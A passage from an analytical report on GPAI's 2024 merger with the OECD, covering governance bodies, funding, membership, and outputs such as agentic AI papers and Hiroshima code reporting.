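It is too early to tell whether the rule has changed what companies do. Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026). In June the Parliament voted to postpone the marking duty until 2 December, as the trade body European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* reports. So by early December, companies had been subject to it for about four months at most.

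## What the 2024 merger changed

In 2023, while GPAI's experts were proposing rules for AI-generated content, member governments failed to renew the agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's Secretariat. A six-month extension gave them until 30 June 2024 to decide what GPAI should become. They approved the concept note for the merger four days before that deadline but did not explain in it why the renewal talks had failed.

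### How members came to choose the OECD

Before the merger, GPAI had stressed its separateness. In the experts' 2022 report, GPAI described itself as "a separate entity from the OECD". In December 2023 its ministers promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". GPAI (2024) recalled this promise in the New Delhi Declaration, which also announced the merger.

At the December summit, members also agreed to set up a small working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen of them joined it at first, and it met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it gave GPAI's Executive Council, where officials represented the member governments, two options:

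- keep GPAI's structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD;
- create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

The officials chose the joint body. Creating a new Secretariat would have protected GPAI's independence, but members would have had less than four months to find it a host, staff and steady funding, and they had struggled to fund the existing one.

They also made it a condition that the new body keep the GPAI brand, include a wide range of countries, serve its members, and involve the experts and Centres in producing several kinds of output. The later revisions suggest that they were worried about the Centres' role, equality between members and control of the budget. On 4 June the Executive Council approved the plan provided that the Secretariat clarified the Centres' role, and one member then asked for clearer wording on the other two points. The final text went to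 ministers on 26 June, and any who did not object within two days were counted as approving it.

India chaired a meeting of ministers in New Delhi on 3 July and announced the result in the Press Information Bureau's *GPAI members come to a consensus about the future vision of GPAI* (2024).

### Who decides now

The merged body has a Council, a Plenary and a Steering Group. The Council is a meeting of ministers, normally held once a year, that sets the general direction and endorses what the Plenary has done. The Plenary includes all members and does most of the governing. It meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus on the work programme, the budget, new members and publications. The Steering Group meets more often to prepare proposals but cannot make decisions.

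OECD staff serve all three bodies. They also coordinate an expert community that combines GPAI's Experts Group with the OECD's network, ONE AI. The combined community has more than 500 specialists, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Work programme | The Steering Committee drafted it and government representatives approved it | The Steering Group helps to prepare it and the Plenary approves it |
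| Reports | Experts led and approved them; ministers welcomed them | OECD staff draft them with experts; the Plenary approves them |
| Non-government members | Six of the 11 seats on the Steering Committee | Seats on the Steering Group; observers in the Plenary |
| Secretariat's money | Voluntary contributions, most recently EUR 54,000 per member | The OECD's core budget, plus EUR 20,000 a year from members that do not pay into it |

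For countries outside the OECD, the most important term is "equal footing", which GPAI defined as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. This also affects recruitment. The OECD was changing its arrangements so that nationals of every member country could apply for jobs in the Secretariat.

The choice of co-chairs has followed this rule. India co-chaired the merged body in 2024 and Serbia in 2025, each alongside Slovakia, an OECD country. The transition plan had guaranteed India and Serbia a place, so the choice for 2026 is better evidence that the rule is being followed. Digital Today reports that Singapore, also outside the OECD, became co-chair with South Korea for that year.

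But members are not fully equal. The partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget has to pass as part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD countries adopt. India and Brazil, which are not OECD members, can help write GPAI's budget but cannot vote on the overall one.

### One paper from outline to publication

Under the concept note, OECD staff draft an outline of each report with the relevant experts and take it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary for comments. The staff then write the full text in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary approves it for publication.

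A paper on "agentic AI", published in February 2026, followed roughly this route. The expert group on AI futures had the subject on its agenda in March 2025, when OECD staff organised a "deep dive" on it (OECD, 2025). Two of those staff, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, prepared the paper, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The fourth Plenary discussed it in November 2025, as did a workshop of more than 190 experts, and 16 national delegations commented.

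According to its abstract, the OECD paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI to help researchers and policymakers use the terms more clearly. It distinguishes a single AI agent, which uses tools to pursue a goal with some autonomy, from agentic AI, in which several agents divide up a complex task and work on it over a long period.

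The list of delegations that commented is a useful test of equal footing. Brazil and Singapore commented, and so did Saudi Arabia, which had not yet joined. Argentina, India, Senegal and Serbia are not on the list, and neither is France, one of GPAI's two founders. Only a modest share of members contributed, 15 of 44, although a paper about definitions may not have seemed urgent to the others.

Volunteer experts led the old process, but OECD employees wrote this paper with advice from experts. The OECD published it in its own series of AI papers, with a document code that identifies it as GPAI work.

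Only outputs that the Plenary approves can carry the GPAI brand. The experts and Centres may still run other projects under an "affiliated brand" with its own logo, but they must first inform the members, who have three weeks to comment. The partnership's budget does not pay for these projects. The concept note gives a proposed lab, incubator and academy as examples of what the Centres might do this way.

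### A rescue

In his Brookings article, Wyckoff predicted that the merger would rescue GPAI by solving all three problems he had identified with its funding, ownership and mission.

The merger terms support him most strongly on funding. The six members outside the OECD would together pay EUR 120,000 a year, and the arrival of Malta and Saudi Arabia in 2026 raised that to EUR 160,000. This is about a tenth of what the old Secretariat would have received if every member had paid. Nearly all the rest must come from the OECD's core budget, to which every OECD country contributes. A government that loses interest can no longer simply stop paying for GPAI's Secretariat, as it could when contributions were voluntary. The members also no longer need a separate hosting agreement, so the crisis of 2023 cannot recur in the same form.

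The merger ended the special position of Canada and France. Their Centres now have one seat each on the Steering Group, the same as Tokyo's. Other governments showed some interest at the start. GPAI (2025) lists heads of delegation from 36 of the 44 countries, including all six from outside the OECD, at the Council meeting in Belgrade in December 2024, though attendance at a summit is a weak measure of commitment.

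Wyckoff's third point was that GPAI would gain "a direct channel" for its work to inform policy recommendations. This is plausible because the OECD's working party on AI governance, created in March 2022, now belongs to the same structure. But Wyckoff made this forecast in September 2024, two months before the first Plenary. When the co-chairs summed up GPAI's work in February 2026, they listed data, tools and analysis, but no OECD recommendation that had begun as a GPAI project.

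### Or a takeover

On the opposite reading, the OECD absorbed GPAI and kept the GPAI name. Much in the concept note supports this too. OECD staff draft the reports, organise the GPAI-branded events and design the databases. Like member governments, they can also invite experts to join.

For the rest of 2024, the government members of the first Steering Group were to come from GPAI's old Steering Committee and the bureau of the OECD's working party. Of these 16 members (15 countries and the EU), 14 already sat on the OECD's bureau. Only India and Serbia were included solely because of GPAI.

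The experts lost the most in the merger. Previously, ministers only had to welcome their reports. Now the Plenary must approve a report by consensus before it can carry GPAI's name, so one government can block a finding it dislikes. Government approval can add authority, as it does for the IPCC's summaries, but it also gives the experts a reason to avoid anything contentious.

Consensus can narrow what the group says, as happened in Belgrade with a political declaration rather than a report. In July 2024, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Five months later, a delegation suggested mentioning the recommendation in the new declaration. The chair declined because the members were "not fully aligned", according to GPAI's record of the meeting. The record does not identify who objected, so it is unclear whether the disagreement came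 from the countries that the merger had added.

The Centres' position is less clear. When it announced the merger, the OECD (2024) promised that they would "continue to take an active role". Exclusion from the new budget did not reduce their funding, because they had never received money from the Secretariat's budget. Their own governments still fund them, and they can still raise money elsewhere, as CEIMIA had done from the UK. They have also kept their projects. But they are no longer central to the partnership. The Centres in Montreal and Paris used to support all of GPAI's working groups, and OECD staff now coordinate the experts.

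The two readings are compatible, since the terms that gave GPAI reliable staff also put those staff in charge of most of the work. The takeover reading describes the daily operation better. The members were not necessarily worse off, because the Executive Council had chosen the OECD over an independent Secretariat, and Wyckoff's account suggests that many governments had never wanted experts to make policy.

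### Where the 44 members came from

The OECD announced the merged body as a partnership of 44 countries across six continents, which sounds like a large expansion from GPAI's previous 29 members. Those 29 were the EU and 28 countries, of which only Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore were outside the OECD. The merger added the 16 OECD countries that had not belonged to GPAI:

| | Countries |
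|---|---|
| In both GPAI and the OECD | 22 |
| In GPAI only | 6 |
| In the OECD only | 16 |
| Total after the merger | 44 |

All the growth in membership therefore came from counting OECD members, and no country joined from outside the two organisations. Non-OECD countries fell from 21% to 14% of GPAI's member countries.

For the OECD, the merger brought in six more countries. Wyckoff thought this made the partnership diverse enough to avoid the criticism that it was not inclusive. The gain may have been smaller than six, since the concept note includes a fee rule for GPAI members that already took part in the OECD's working party.

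In both of their 2024 declarations, ministers said they wanted more members from poorer or emerging economies. The next two countries to join were Malta and Saudi Arabia, both high-income, in February 2026. This brought the total to 46 countries plus the EU.

The admission of Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, is also difficult to reconcile with GPAI's stated values. A new member must show that it actively advances responsible AI "grounded in human rights", both at home and abroad. Ministers had reaffirmed "values of democracy" in Belgrade, and the United States had joined GPAI to promote a democratic alternative to China. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) presents membership as part of the kingdom's effort to shape global AI governance. Members admit newcomers by consensus, so no existing member blocked Saudi Arabia's admission.

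### What the merged body has produced

The merger's first product was the Belgrade Declaration of 4 December 2024. In it, ministers promised analysis and best practices on subjects including employment, data governance, intellectual property, agriculture and biotechnology (GPAI, 2024). They also confirmed GPAI as the body's official name, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The Government of Serbia's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on Artificial Intelligence adopted* reports that one delegation needed more time for its internal procedures, but all 44 countries and the EU eventually agreed. The OECD would not have issued this text without GPAI, but GPAI had issued declarations before the merger, and this one set no budget or deadline for any project.

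Ministers also committed to meet next in Bratislava. In May 2025 Slovakia said in the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025) that it would host a GPAI summit on 25 and 26 November, where ministers would adopt a Bratislava Declaration. Slovakia did hold an AI forum on those days. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, lists its main events as a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on skills. The list includes no GPAI Council, and OECD's *GPAI Declarations* has no entry after Belgrade. The GPAI ministerial meeting was apparently postponed by three months.

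The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. This time the result was only a summary by the two co-chairs, which did not require ministers to agree a text. GPAI (2026) named several key projects, and most of them extend things the OECD already ran or had begun:

- **Policy tracking.** The OECD's AI policy observatory, an online database and research site, dates from 2020. The new plans include live data on computing capacity and investment.
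- **Tools for trustworthy AI.** GPAI wants more open-source tools for an OECD catalogue. The OECD had published a framework for comparing such tools in 2021.
- **Agentic AI.** The OECD's expert group on AI futures existed before the merger and would probably have taken up the subject anyway.
- **A policy toolkit.** Governments can use it to review their AI policies and find examples from elsewhere. Countries outside GPAI are helping to develop it, though the OECD already worked with more than 100 countries.
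- **Agriculture.** Ministers had put this on their list in Belgrade, and it has the weakest connection to the OECD's earlier AI work.

#### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

The most widely used of these projects may be the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. Organisations answer questions about practices such as identifying risks, handling incidents and labelling AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. It published 25 reports in 2025, the framework's first year. The OECD simplified the form in May 2026 and received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

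This is a good result for a voluntary scheme, but GPAI deserves little credit for it. The G7 asked the OECD to develop the framework, and the OECD would have done so without the merger. GPAI contributes an audience of 46 governments, some of which might encourage their companies to report.

#### Further work on agentic AI

In September 2026 the OECD followed its paper on definitions with *Agentic AI in organisations*, which draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors to examine how they use and govern agentic systems. This paper is closer to GPAI's original purpose of connecting theory and practice, and the OECD lists it under GPAI's name as well as its own. But the OECD is the only named author, and its staff routinely interview practitioners. Here too, the merger seems to have changed the label and the group of governments involved more than the research.

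#### The Centres' own events

The Centres' workshops are easier to attribute to GPAI. In May 2025 the Tokyo Centre held a two-day innovation workshop, continuing the series that began in Montreal in 2023. More than 170 people took part, according to the OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), compared with 78 experts and officials in Montreal. The OECD called it a "GPAI associated" event, apparently using the affiliated brand. In February 2026 the three Centres also reported to ministers on pilot projects, competitions and work with young people. The OECD had no equivalent of the Centres before the merger, so it probably would not have organised this work itself. The work is also the part of GPAI that the merged body does not have to fund from its budget.
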